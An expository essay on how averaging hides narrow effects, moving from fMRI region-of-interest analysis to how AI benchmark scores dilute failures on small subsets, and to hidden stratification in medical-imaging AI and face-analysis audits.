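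They object to averaging because the mean estimates the activation without bias only if the whole area responds uniformly. Saxe and colleagues reply that researchers should test for uniformity rather than assume it, and that a single voxel is itself an average over hundreds of thousands of neurons. They cite studies of the pattern of responses across the voxels of the face area, which a mean alone could not have shown. The pattern distinguished faces from other things but not, for example, bottles from shoes, which supports the view that the area specializes in faces.

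The two sides also disagree about where the gain in power comes from. Saxe and colleagues attribute it to testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels. Researchers evidently found it hard to correct for that many tests. Of 1,705 articles in a database of imaging studies that reported a *p*-value for a brain location in the preceding five years, 49% gave only uncorrected ones. Friston and Henson answer that power depends on how much of the brain a researcher searches, and that anyone can limit a voxel-by-voxel search to a small volume. Soares and colleagues describe this as a standard option called small-volume correction, which still tests each voxel separately but corrects only for the voxels inside the region.

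The schizophrenia study suggests that searching fewer voxels is not always enough. Its voxel-by-voxel tests used small-volume correction and still failed in both halves. A test at fixed coordinates loses power when people's peaks lie in different places, however few coordinates it covers. But Friston and Henson would also let the location of the maximum vary between people. They would take each person's maximum from smoothed data, in which every voxel is a weighted average of its neighbours. This is close to averaging a small sphere around the peak, which worked for Tong and colleagues. Both sides therefore average a limited set of voxels in each person, and Saxe and colleagues note that the two kinds of average often agree in practice.

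A localizer also draws researchers' attention to the area it finds. Friston and Henson point out that comparing faces with objects also activates other areas in the occipital and superior temporal cortex, yet many people would say that "the" face area processes faces. To guard against this, Saxe and colleagues recommend combining several localized regions or adding a whole-brain analysis.

One argument against a separate localizer scan is that it is inefficient. Friston and Henson would instead show faces and objects within the main experiment, under each of its conditions, so that all the data help to estimate the noise. Saxe and colleagues respond that this can add conditions nobody is interested in and leave less scanning time for the important ones. Which side is right probably depends on the experiment. A stronger objection is that if an area's preference for faces changes with the task,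 a localizer that uses one task may mark the wrong voxels for an experiment that uses another.

### What voxels share

Averaging voxels preserves any signal or noise they share. If a fluctuation common to the whole region accounts for a fifth of every voxel's variance and the rest is independent across voxels, the mean of 100 voxels has 0.208 times the variance of a single voxel, and the common fluctuation makes up 96% of that variance.

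A correlation of about a fifth between voxels in the same region is realistic. Korhonen, Saarimäki and colleagues (2017), in *Consistency of Regions of Interest as nodes of fMRI functional brain networks*, scanned 13 people at rest and measured how strongly the signals of different voxels correlated over time. They used three atlases to divide the brain into regions. The average correlation between voxels in the same region was 0.20 and 0.19 in the two anatomical atlases, and 0.29 in the third, which also took account of connections between brain areas. For voxels in different regions, it was about 0.07. The two distributions overlapped considerably, so many voxels had no more in common with their own region than with another. A second dataset, with 28 people, gave very similar results.

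The average correlation within a region, which Korhonen and colleagues call its consistency, was twice as high in the most consistent regions as in the least consistent. In the two anatomical atlases, larger regions tended to be less consistent (correlations of −0.35 and −0.38), although the decline levelled off beyond a few hundred voxels. This fits Poldrack's concern about large regions. The third atlas, whose regions were smaller and more equal in size, showed no such trend.

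Averaging can also make two regions look more closely related than their voxels are. If voxels in the same region have a correlation of *φ* and voxels in different regions have a correlation of *c*, the means of two large regions have a correlation of about *c*/*φ*. For example, voxel correlations of 0.07 between regions and 0.20 within them would give 0.35 between the means. Korhonen and colleagues found that pairs of regions with a correlation of 0.2 between their voxels could reach 0.6 between their means.

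The mean doesn't show where the fluctuation shared by a region's voxels comes from. If the shared fluctuation comes from brain activity and the part that varies independently between voxels is noise, averaging improves the measurement. But breathing and heartbeat also affect the signal in many voxels at once. If they cause the shared fluctuation and the independent part reflects local brain activity, averaging keeps the noise and discards the activity. Korhonen and colleagues could not tell from their data which of these explained the strong correlations between inconsistent regions.

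Averaging treats a concentrated effect like independent noise, because most voxels do not share it, whereas a diffuse effect survives.

### When the effect is almost everywhere

Diffuse effects seem to be common in studies of differences between people. Cremers and colleagues found weak, widespread correlations between brain activity and agreeableness in 485 people. In their simulations, testing each voxel separately missed more than nine in ten correlations of this kind. These results show that voxel-by-voxel tests detect diffuse effects poorly, but they don't show that averaging would do better.

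A simple calculation suggests that averaging could help detect a weak effect spread across a region. Suppose a region has 100 voxels. Across people, the activity of any two voxels correlates at 0.2, and each voxel's activity correlates at 0.1 with some trait. The region's mean activity then correlates with the trait at 0.1/√0.208, or about 0.22. In a study of 150 people, a single voxel has about a 9% chance of passing *p* < .01, the threshold in the simulation, and a 23% chance of passing *p* < .05. The mean has a 77% chance of passing *p* < .05, so most of the improvement comes from averaging rather than from the milder threshold.

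Now suppose that only four of the 100 voxels are related to the trait, with a correlation of 0.7 each, and that the average correlation between voxels is still 0.2. The mean's correlation with the trait is then only 0.06, and a study of 150 people would have just a 12% chance of detecting it at *p* < .05. Each of the four voxels would pass *p* < .01 in about 84% of studies with 20 people.

Averaging helps detect a diffuse effect when the correlations mostly run in the same direction. If half of the 100 weak correlations were negative, they would cancel the positive ones, and the mean would be unrelated to the trait. Cremers and colleagues describe their simulated correlations by absolute size, so averaging over a region might have helped much less than the 77% suggests.

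*Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* measured the benefit of broad tests on real scans. It analyzed connections instead of voxels, where a connection is the correlation between the activity of two brain areas. The study used 268 areas, which form 35,778 pairs. The researchers compared each of seven tasks with rest and treated the results from all roughly 1,000 people as the truth. They then drew 500 small samples for each task and sample size, and counted how often different tests detected the differences seen in the full group.

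Some of these tests examined each connection separately. Others averaged the connections within or between ten large brain networks, and one combined these averages into a single test of the whole brain. The researchers also compared two kinds of correction for multiple comparisons. The strict kind limits the chance of even one false positive, while the lenient kind limits the expected share of false positives among all positive results. The table shows average power with 40 people, more than a typical study has.

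| Test | Power | Connections reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Each connection, strict correction | 10% | Nearly all |
| Each connection, lenient correction | 40% | Nearly all |
| Each network average, lenient correction | 75% | About 70% |
| Whole brain | 100% | No location given |

The broad tests did well because the effects were widespread. In the full dataset, 66% of connections differed significantly between task and rest with the strict correction, and 87% with the lenient one. Averaging also made the effects stand out more, with 58% of network averages showing at least a medium-sized effect, compared with only 23% of individual connections.

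Only part of the gain in the table comes from averaging. Changing the correction alone raised the power of the connection-by-connection test from 10% to 40%, and averaging over networks then raised power to 75%. The percentages also measure different things. A network test succeeds when it detects a change in the average of hundreds of connections, while the whole-brain test gives only a single yes or no, and yes is correct when most of the brain really does change.

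The 70% figure may also understate how much information about location the averages lose. The researchers counted a connection as correct if it changed in the same direction as the result for its network, so random guessing would get about half right. Because they assigned every connection some true effect, however small, the other 30% or so of connections in the detected networks changed in the opposite direction. Even where the network averages detected a real change, they hid a good deal of cancellation between connections.

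It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond comparisons of tasks with rest. Those comparisons produce large differences, which were even larger in this dataset because the resting scans were longer. In other research, correlations between brain connections and behaviour were about a tenth as large, and network tests of them showed no clear advantage over tests of single connections. The researchers suggest that such effects may be weaker or more varied. If the effects differ in direction within a network, they would cancel when averaged, which would explain why averaging did not help.

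### Matching the scale to the effect

According to *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, power depends most on how well the scale of a test matches the extent of the effect. The schizophrenia study fits this rule too, since averaging over a patch of voxels around each person's peak showed the difference between patients and controls more clearly than either a single voxel or the whole region did. A broad test can hide a local effect, such as damage that begins in one area, and it gives a doctor little guidance on where to stimulate the brain.

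To choose the right scale, researchers must guess how widespread the effect is, and a small study can badly mislead them. In the data on agreeableness, the strongest correlation in any voxel was 0.25 among all 485 people. In a sample of 30, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to pass *p* < .001. Any voxel that passes must appear more than twice as strongly related to the trait as it really is, and the many voxels that fail look unrelated. The map then shows a few intense spots, even though the true effect is weak and widespread. Cremers and colleagues call this a "localizationist bias". When they drew several samples of 30 people, the spots almost never appeared in the same places.

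A researcher can rely less on a correct guess by starting with a broad test and narrowing the search only if that test finds something. The statisticians who developed tests for clusters of voxels recommended this order for exploratory studies. It works less well for concentrated effects, which the broad test may miss. Running tests at several scales from the start, like the earlier pairing of an average with a search, avoids that problem.

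A test has to match an effect's pattern as well as its size, because some effects appear only in the pattern of activity across voxels. MRC CBU's *Analyzing for pattern-information, not regional-average activation*, a page from a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates this with a simulated region of 113 voxels. The region's average hardly differs between two conditions, but an analysis of the fine-grained pattern can reveal the effect. Averaging over a smaller patch would also fail if the patch contained both increases and decreases.

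Other effects may be scattered over distant parts of the brain. Cox and Rogers, in *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, tested how well common methods find such effects. They trained a small artificial neural network ten times and treated each training run as one person. Some of the simulated neurons together encoded which of two categories an item belonged to, although their individual responses varied from run to run. Cox and Rogers represented each neuron as a voxel and added noise. In one version they placed the informative neurons side by side, and in another they scattered them over four separate regions, among neurons that carried no information about the category.

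Comparing average activity, after smoothing over neighbours, missed the joint code in both versions. A *searchlight* analysis trains a classifier, a program that predicts the category, on one small neighbourhood at a time. It found almost all the informative neurons when they lay together but missed them when they were scattered, because no single neighbourhood then contained enough of the code. One standard classifier trained on the whole brain at once picked out only three neurons, and another gave some weight to every neuron, so it did not show which ones mattered.

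Cox and Rogers then used a classifier that tends to select a small number of voxels that are near each other and in similar places in different people, but can also select voxels that are not. It found almost all of the joint code in both versions. It also identified the category of new items correctly 68% of the time, compared with 57% and 59% for the two standard classifiers and 50% for guessing.

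Cox and Rogers also applied these methods to scans of ten people who had looked at 90 pictures of celebrities, famous places and objects. The standard methods located the difference between faces and other pictures towards the back of the brain, as earlier research had. The new classifier found informative voxels in all four lobes, and it remained highly accurate after they removed the known face and place areas from the data. Because the faces belonged to celebrities, some of this widespread signal may come from memories of the person rather than the sight of a face. For pictures of places, the classifier found a local signal consistent with the other methods, which shows that it does not spread every effect across the brain.

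## How a benchmark score is built and how far a narrow failure moves it

Brain researchers who suspect that a region is too large can return to the scan and average fewer voxels, but people who read a published AI score usually have only the average. How much a narrow failure changes that average depends on how the evaluator graded the items and weighted the results.

### From item results to an index

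An evaluator grades each item. Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and some give partial credit. If a model attempts an item several times, its result on that item is the average grade. The model's accuracy on the benchmark is the mean of its results across all items.

The table shows how Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index weights its nine benchmarks. Dividing a benchmark's weight by its number of items gives the most that one item can move the index, which runs from 0 to 100.

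| Benchmark | Items | Weight | Most that one item can move the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | 15% | Depends on comparisons with other models |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 5% | 0.008 points |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 100 | 5% | 0.05 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to software) | 132 | 15% | 0.11 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 66 | 10% | 0.15 points |
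| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific tasks) | 70 | 15% | 0.21 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research) | 40 | 10% | 0.25 points |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 15% | 0.003 points through accuracy, plus any change in the hallucination rate |
| HLE-Diamond (difficult questions) | 1,000 | 10% | 0.01 points |

One CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. If all 5,156 items had equal weight, AA-Omniscience would make up 58% of the index and CritPt less than 1%.

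When grading rules let one mistake fail a whole task, a small recurring fault can lower a benchmark score more. GDP.pdf has 1,275 grading criteria for its 100 tasks, and an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion for its task. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about half the tasks. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task in which the model breaks a safeguard, however much of the work it completed.

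AA-Briefcase scores models with an Elo rating, like those used in chess, instead of accuracy. A model's rating rises when graders prefer its work to that of other models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a value between 0 and 1, so 100 rating points are worth 0.75 points of the index.

Models with very different abilities can have the same overall score. The machine-learning researcher Raschka cites Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 on the index. It scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same overall score.

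### How weights limit the effect of a subset

Suppose an evaluator divides a benchmark into *k* subsets that do not overlap. If subset *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and accuracy *a*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the score is

*S* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

When accuracy on a subset with weight *w* falls by *d* and nothing else changes, the score falls by *wd*. This is the dilution formula *εδ* again, with the subset's weight as the share of active units and the drop in accuracy as the effect. A voxel's response could in principle be strong enough to show up in the mean of a large region, but accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the subset can lower the score by at most 100*w* points. A failure on 0.5% of a benchmark therefore lowers the score by at most half a point, however serious the failure is.

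Evaluators can change this limit by changing the weights. For example, a benchmark might have 10,000 items in 20 topics. The smallest topic, pharmacology, might have 100 items, 50 of them about drug doses for children.

| Weighting | Weight of the 50 items | Weight if the benchmark is one of ten in an index |
|---|---|---|
| Every item counts equally | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Every topic counts equally | 2.5% | 0.25% |

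With equal topic weights, a fall from 90% to zero on these 50 items lowers the benchmark score by 2.25 points instead of 0.45. The score also becomes slightly noisier because the 100 pharmacology items now count for more. If accuracy is 90% on every topic and the other topics are equal in size, the standard error rises from 0.30 to 0.32 points, which is still small enough to make the 2.25-point drop easy to see.

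Weighting topics equally helps only if the failure is in a small topic. If the 50 items belonged to a topic with 1,000 items, they would make up 0.25% of the score, half their share when every item counts equally. If they were spread evenly over all 20 topics, reweighting the topics would make no difference.

Some subsets have no weight. Artificial Analysis describes its Intelligence Index as primarily text-based and in English, so a model that lost its ability to understand Yoruba would get the same score. The company measures 16 languages, including Yoruba, in a separate index based on multiple-choice questions. If each language counts equally there, a fall in one language from 90% to 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options, would lower that index by about four points.

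### Fifty failures among 10,000 items

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 equally weighted items, 50 of them on children's doses. A model answers 9,000 items correctly, including 45 of those 50. A new version gets all 50 wrong and does as well as before on everything else, so its score falls from 90% to 89.55%.

The standard error of the score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 points. The drop of 0.45 points is 1.5 standard errors, less than the 1.645 an evaluator testing only for a decline would require. This assumes the old version's accuracy is known exactly. If the evaluator tested the two versions on different samples of questions, both scores would vary, and the z-score would be only about 1.1.

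If a model failed every item in a subset, the subset would need about 55 items to reach the threshold of 1.645. If accuracy on the subset fell from 90% to 60%, it would need about 165 items.

Testing both versions on the same items can make the comparison much more sensitive, because items with the same result both times cancel out. Let *b* be the number of items that change from right to wrong and *c* the number that change from wrong to right. The z-score is then

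*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

If only the 45 items change, *z* is 6.7 and the decline is clearly significant. But a new version usually changes other answers too. If 600 other items change in each direction, *b* is 645, *c* is 600 and *z* is about 1.3. In that case the *churn*, the share of items whose result changes in either direction, is about 12%. The decline stops being significant once roughly 350 other items change in each direction.

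Some changes may be random, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If all 1,200 other changes are random, averaging five runs of each version raises *z* to about 2.9. If they persist across runs, more runs will not raise *z*.

The failure is clear from the results for the 50 items alone, because a model that still had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 50 wrong with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. But the evaluator can see this only if they kept those results and know that the 50 items belong together.

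### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions like them

NIST calls accuracy on the benchmark's own items *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. The standard error of 0.3 points applies to generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for NIST by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), compares ways of estimating both.

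The usual standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes the luck of which questions ended up in the test. When the questions are fixed, the only noise comes from inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If each version in the example always answered a given question the same way, the decline of 0.45 points would be certain for these 10,000 items but still uncertain for questions like them. We could not tell from either result that the decline came from children's doses.

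Keller and colleagues recommend using a *generalized linear mixed model*, an explicit statistical model of how the results arise. It estimates the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the AI model's capability minus the question's difficulty. When they applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from plain averages but less uncertain. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

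The estimated difficulties showed that chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Evaluators who group questions by how hard people expect them to be may therefore miss the groups that matter for AI systems.

The simple version assumes that the same questions are hard for every model, and a narrow failure violates this assumption. If a capable model misses 50 questions that weaker models get right, its estimated capability and its average both fall only slightly. But each of the 50 errors is unlikely given the question's estimated difficulty, so an evaluator can find the failure by comparing the model's result on each question with the prediction.

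### HARMONY, a measure of evenness

Readers who see only a benchmark score would benefit from a warning when the underlying performance is uneven. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a measure for this purpose, called HARMONY, in *The Flaw of Averages*. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when performance is spread evenly across a benchmark's subdomains.

The calculation starts with the weights *w*ᵢ, the accuracies *a*ᵢ and the overall score *S*. Each subdomain gets a closeness value:

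*K*ᵢ = exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *S*) / *b*)²)

This value is 1 for a subdomain whose accuracy equals the overall score and close to 0 for one far above or below it. The constant *b* (unrelated to the number of changed items above) sets the scale for measuring that distance. It is 1.48 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points.

Multiplying each closeness value by the subdomain's weight and dividing by the total gives shares *p*ᵢ that add up to 1. HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

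HARMONY = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln *k*

HARMONY is 1 when two subdomains have equal size and equal accuracy. If one contains 90% of the items and the other 10%, HARMONY is only 0.47, even with equal accuracy. A low value can therefore mean that the model's accuracy is uneven, that the benchmark is unbalanced, or both. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend this, because an average that mostly reflects one subdomain is weak evidence of broad competence.

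Most benchmarks lack suitable subdomains, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues derive them from the tested model's answer probabilities. They treat two items as similar if the model assigns similar probabilities to their possible answers. A clustering algorithm then tries 2 to 20 groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best separated groups. To check the similarity measure, they wrote questions along with true paraphrases and lookalikes that share words but have different answers. The measure identified 78% of the paraphrases and mistook only 2% of the lookalikes for paraphrases.

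The groups are not independent of the results, though, because the same probabilities also determine the model's answers. A group may consist partly of questions on which the model makes similar mistakes. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with groups based only on the text of the questions. The two sets of HARMONY values correlated at 0.90 and differed by 0.11 on average. The broad pattern therefore did not depend on the model's own groups, but individual values could change noticeably.

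The study tested 36 open-weight models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. On benchmarks where average HARMONY was low, it also tended to vary more from model to model. Larger models performed less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families and more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families. As two OLMo models were trained on more text, their HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily, while their overall accuracy changed only slightly.

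### What rebalancing did to the scores

To test how much the scores depended on the mix of questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed items that closely resembled others, from about 5% of the items in the most harmonious benchmarks to as many as half in the least harmonious. This generally raised HARMONY. Accuracy stayed stable on benchmarks that were already harmonious, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It often shifted significantly on the others, including PubMedQA, which tests understanding of biomedical research.

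The pattern remained when they removed the same share of items from every benchmark, at five levels from 10% to 50%, so the larger shifts don't seem to result simply from removing more items.

The models stayed the same, so only the weights *w*ᵢ changed. If the score shifts, accuracy differed between the removed and the remaining items. The new score is not necessarily more correct, because the best mix of items depends on what users need. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present the removal as a diagnostic test, not as a way to build benchmarks.

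Their results for MMLU's college physics questions show how uneven a model can be. Qwen3-4B got 58.8% right overall. The published percentages imply that it answered all 12 questions on solid-state physics correctly, but only 2 of the 17 in a group labelled as physics phenomena and applications. Some of the other contrasts are weaker because they rest on few questions. In electromagnetism, Qwen3-4B scored 83.3% and the larger Qwen3-14B scored 66.7%, despite Qwen3-14B's much higher overall score. That group has only six questions, so the difference is a single answer.

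HARMONY does not always reflect such gaps. Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 17.6% to 100% across the physics groups, but only from 80.4% to 91.9% across three groups of college biology questions. Yet the model's HARMONY was higher for physics (0.815) than for biology (0.784). One reason is that *b* grows when accuracies are widely scattered, so HARMONY measures deviations relative to the usual scatter. Averaged over the Qwen3 models, HARMONY was higher for biology.

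The failure on children's doses would also barely change HARMONY. Its formula multiplies each region's contribution by the region's weight, so a small region has little effect, although Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that entropy is especially sensitive to small regions with poor performance. Suppose the 50 items form one subdomain, the other 9,950 form 19 equal ones, and accuracy is 90% in all 20. If accuracy on the 50 items falls to zero, HARMONY falls only from 0.988 to 0.983. The measure is useful for judging whether a score represents most of a benchmark, but it can dilute a narrow failure almost as much as the score does.

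Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that a different clustering could change the results, and that a benchmark with high HARMONY may still cover too little or contain questions that models saw in training. They tried the measure on only two benchmarks that aren't multiple choice. They recommend it as a supplement to results by subdomain, which show where the weaknesses are.

### What aggregate scores do well

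An average over 10,000 items detects a widespread decline better than a score on 50 items does. If a new version is one percentage point worse on every kind of question, the overall score falls by 3.3 standard errors. On 50 items alone, the standard error is 4.2 points, so a one-point decline would be indistinguishable from noise.

Aggregates are also good for ranking models, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI measured how similar model rankings are across 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

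*Factor analysis* estimates how much of the variation in many test scores a few underlying quantities could explain. Psychologists developed it after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied a related method, *principal component analysis*, to 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component explained 90%. In tests of people, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

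The number of factors depends partly on the method. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one analysis attributes 72% of the variance that the tests share to a single factor. Another, which assumes a logistic relationship, attributes 41%, 37% and 14% to three factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks, in which they act over many steps, but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics.

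Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index on this common factor. Its *Methodology* explains that the index estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from whatever results are available, without using fixed weights, much as a school could compare students who took different exams. A narrow failure can affect the index only through a benchmark score, which has already diluted it.

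In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They used these answers to estimate each item's difficulty, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and which of several abilities it draws on. They then tested a new model one item at a time, using its earlier answers to choose the most informative next item. After 16 items, they could predict its accuracy on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. Choosing items with less text to process reduced the total text by 85% for the same prediction accuracy. The main analysis left out models that reason at length before answering, although a preliminary test suggested that the method works for them too.

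This is strong evidence that much of a benchmark is redundant for measuring general ability. But 16 questions are unlikely to include one on children's doses. The method estimates the remaining answers from the behaviour of earlier models, so it would predict a normal result for a new model with an unusual weakness. Its average error of nearly 7 points is also about 15 times the drop the failure caused in the benchmark score.

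### Why a common factor leaves room for a narrow failure

A factor that explains 75% of the variance in models' scores on a benchmark still leaves considerable differences between predicted and actual scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a model's score will typically differ from the prediction by about 7.5 points.

More importantly, the explained variance is calculated across many models and tests, so one failure barely changes it. Suppose researchers test 150 models on 200 subsets, with a standard deviation of 15 points on each subset. One model then falls 90 points below its expected accuracy on one subset. This drop is six standard deviations, but it affects only one of 30,000 results. It adds about 0.1% to the total variance, and the share explained by the factor drops from 75% to 74.9%. The effect would be even smaller in most published analyses, because they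 use average scores from a few benchmarks instead of 200 subsets.

The high figures also depend on which models researchers compare. Krakauer points out that early language models were bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which makes all scores rise together. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers optimize for known benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the later group contains only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even in random data.

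*DEPART* (2026) gives stronger evidence of specialization by separating a model's general level from its strengths on each benchmark. On language-understanding tasks, the general level accounted for 66.7% of the variance. On reasoning tasks, the combination of model and benchmark accounted for 46.3%, more than the general level did. A model's result on a reasoning benchmark typically differed by about 12 points from what its general level and the benchmark's difficulty would suggest, while general levels differed by only about 6 points. The combination of model and language accounted for another 7% to 9% of the variance in both groups of tasks.

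*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a *bifactor model*, in which each item depends on a general factor and on a second factor that affects only its own benchmark. Researchers can use this model to see how much a benchmark adds beyond general ability. A failure on 50 items inside the benchmark would still be hard to see, because neither factor is specific to those items.

### Keeping the item results

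Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should publish the item results they usually discard. Test developers in education and psychology already examine each question before relying on a total score, and check whether the questions measure the same ability.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrate two statistics for benchmark items. An item's *difficulty* is the average result of many models on it. Its *discrimination* is the correlation between the models' results on the item and their total score on all the other items. On one MMLU question the correlation was 0.84, so strong models usually got it right and weak ones usually got it wrong. On others it was close to zero or negative, which can mean the question is ambiguous or has a wrong answer key. MMLU-Pro, a harder, expert-reviewed successor, had far fewer such questions, but still some.

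Item results can also show that a benchmark measures something other than its label suggests. One task in a benchmark called BabiQA tests simple deduction: if wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of? Jiang and colleagues grouped the task's 1,000 items by how models' results on them varied together. The items fell into three groups, which differed by the animal in the correct answer. Some of the difference between models therefore seems to come from a preference for naming certain animals rather than from skill at deduction. On MMLU-Pro, questions in the same academic subject could depend on different abilities, so reporting results by subject may not separate a model's strengths from its weaknesses.

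These statistics describe items across many models, so one model's failure would barely change them. But they give an expected result for each item, which an evaluator can compare with a new model's results. To make such comparisons easier, Jiang and colleagues collect item results in a public repository called OpenEval, which covered 64 benchmarks in April 2026.

The main objection is that developers might train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores meaningless. Some researchers therefore want to encrypt benchmark data or restrict access to it. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives data owners an advantage, and that open results help others detect such contamination. A compromise would be to publish an identifier, a topic and a result for each item but keep the questions private. Outsiders could then see that a model had failed every item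 on children's doses, if the evaluator had labelled the topic that narrowly.

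## AI systems that fail on a subset under a good score

An evaluator can check results by topic only if somebody has labelled the items by topic. In medical imaging, the labels are often too coarse for that. For example, a set of scans may be labelled for lung cancer but not for whether the tumour is solid or less dense. The two kinds look different, and a system may recognise only one. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem *hidden stratification*. The data contain subsets that nobody has identified, and the overall score mostly reflects the larger ones. The researchers expected this to matter especially in medicine, because serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones.

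### The chest drain

Their clearest example is a program that looks for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. It gives each X-ray a score, and a higher score means a collapsed lung is more likely. Researchers often summarize such programs by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The program's AUC was 0.87, close to an earlier published result.

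Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In the test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for these cases and only 0.77 for those without a drain. When the program flagged a collapsed lung, it was correct in 90% of cases with a drain and 60% of cases without one. It seems to have learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease. It therefore worked less well for untreated patients, whose lives are in danger, than for treated patients, who were mostly out of danger.

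If all three AUC values came from the same X-rays of people without a collapsed lung, the overall value would be the weighted average of the other two, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The reported value is only 0.87, so the three probably don't come from exactly the same set of these X-rays. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is still large, and a hospital that saw only the overall AUC would overestimate how well the program works for its untreated patients.

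A program for detecting hip fractures had an even better overall result, with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 that were subtle. These percentages imply that it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. Finding cervical fractures as reliably as the others would have raised the overall detection rate by just one percentage point.

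### Three ways to look for hidden subsets

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the weakness in the hip program by *schema completion*, which means listing the important subsets in advance and labelling the test images accordingly. This makes results easy to report, but it takes a lot of work and misses any subset the experts didn't think of.

The team found the problem with chest drains by *error auditing*. A radiologist looked through the program's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not, so that the team could compare how well the program did on the two groups. An auditor only has to label subsets that look suspicious, but may overlook a rare one.

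The third approach used a clustering algorithm to group the images by the features that the program had extracted from them, then compared error rates between groups. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. For X-rays of bones and joints, the algorithm found no meaningful division. A person still has to examine the groups and decide what the images in each one have in common, as with many later search methods.

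The bone and joint X-rays also show that a weak result on a subset may be harmless. A program that sorted these images into normal and abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. A radiologist who checked the original labels found that only 60% of the images with this disease had been labeled abnormal, so the program had learned from many mislabeled examples. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubted that the weakness mattered to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

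### Face analysis by skin type and gender

In an earlier audit, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) chose the subsets in advance instead of searching for them. They tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows the error rates.

| Program | Everyone | Women | Darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
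|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 10.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 20.3% | 22.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

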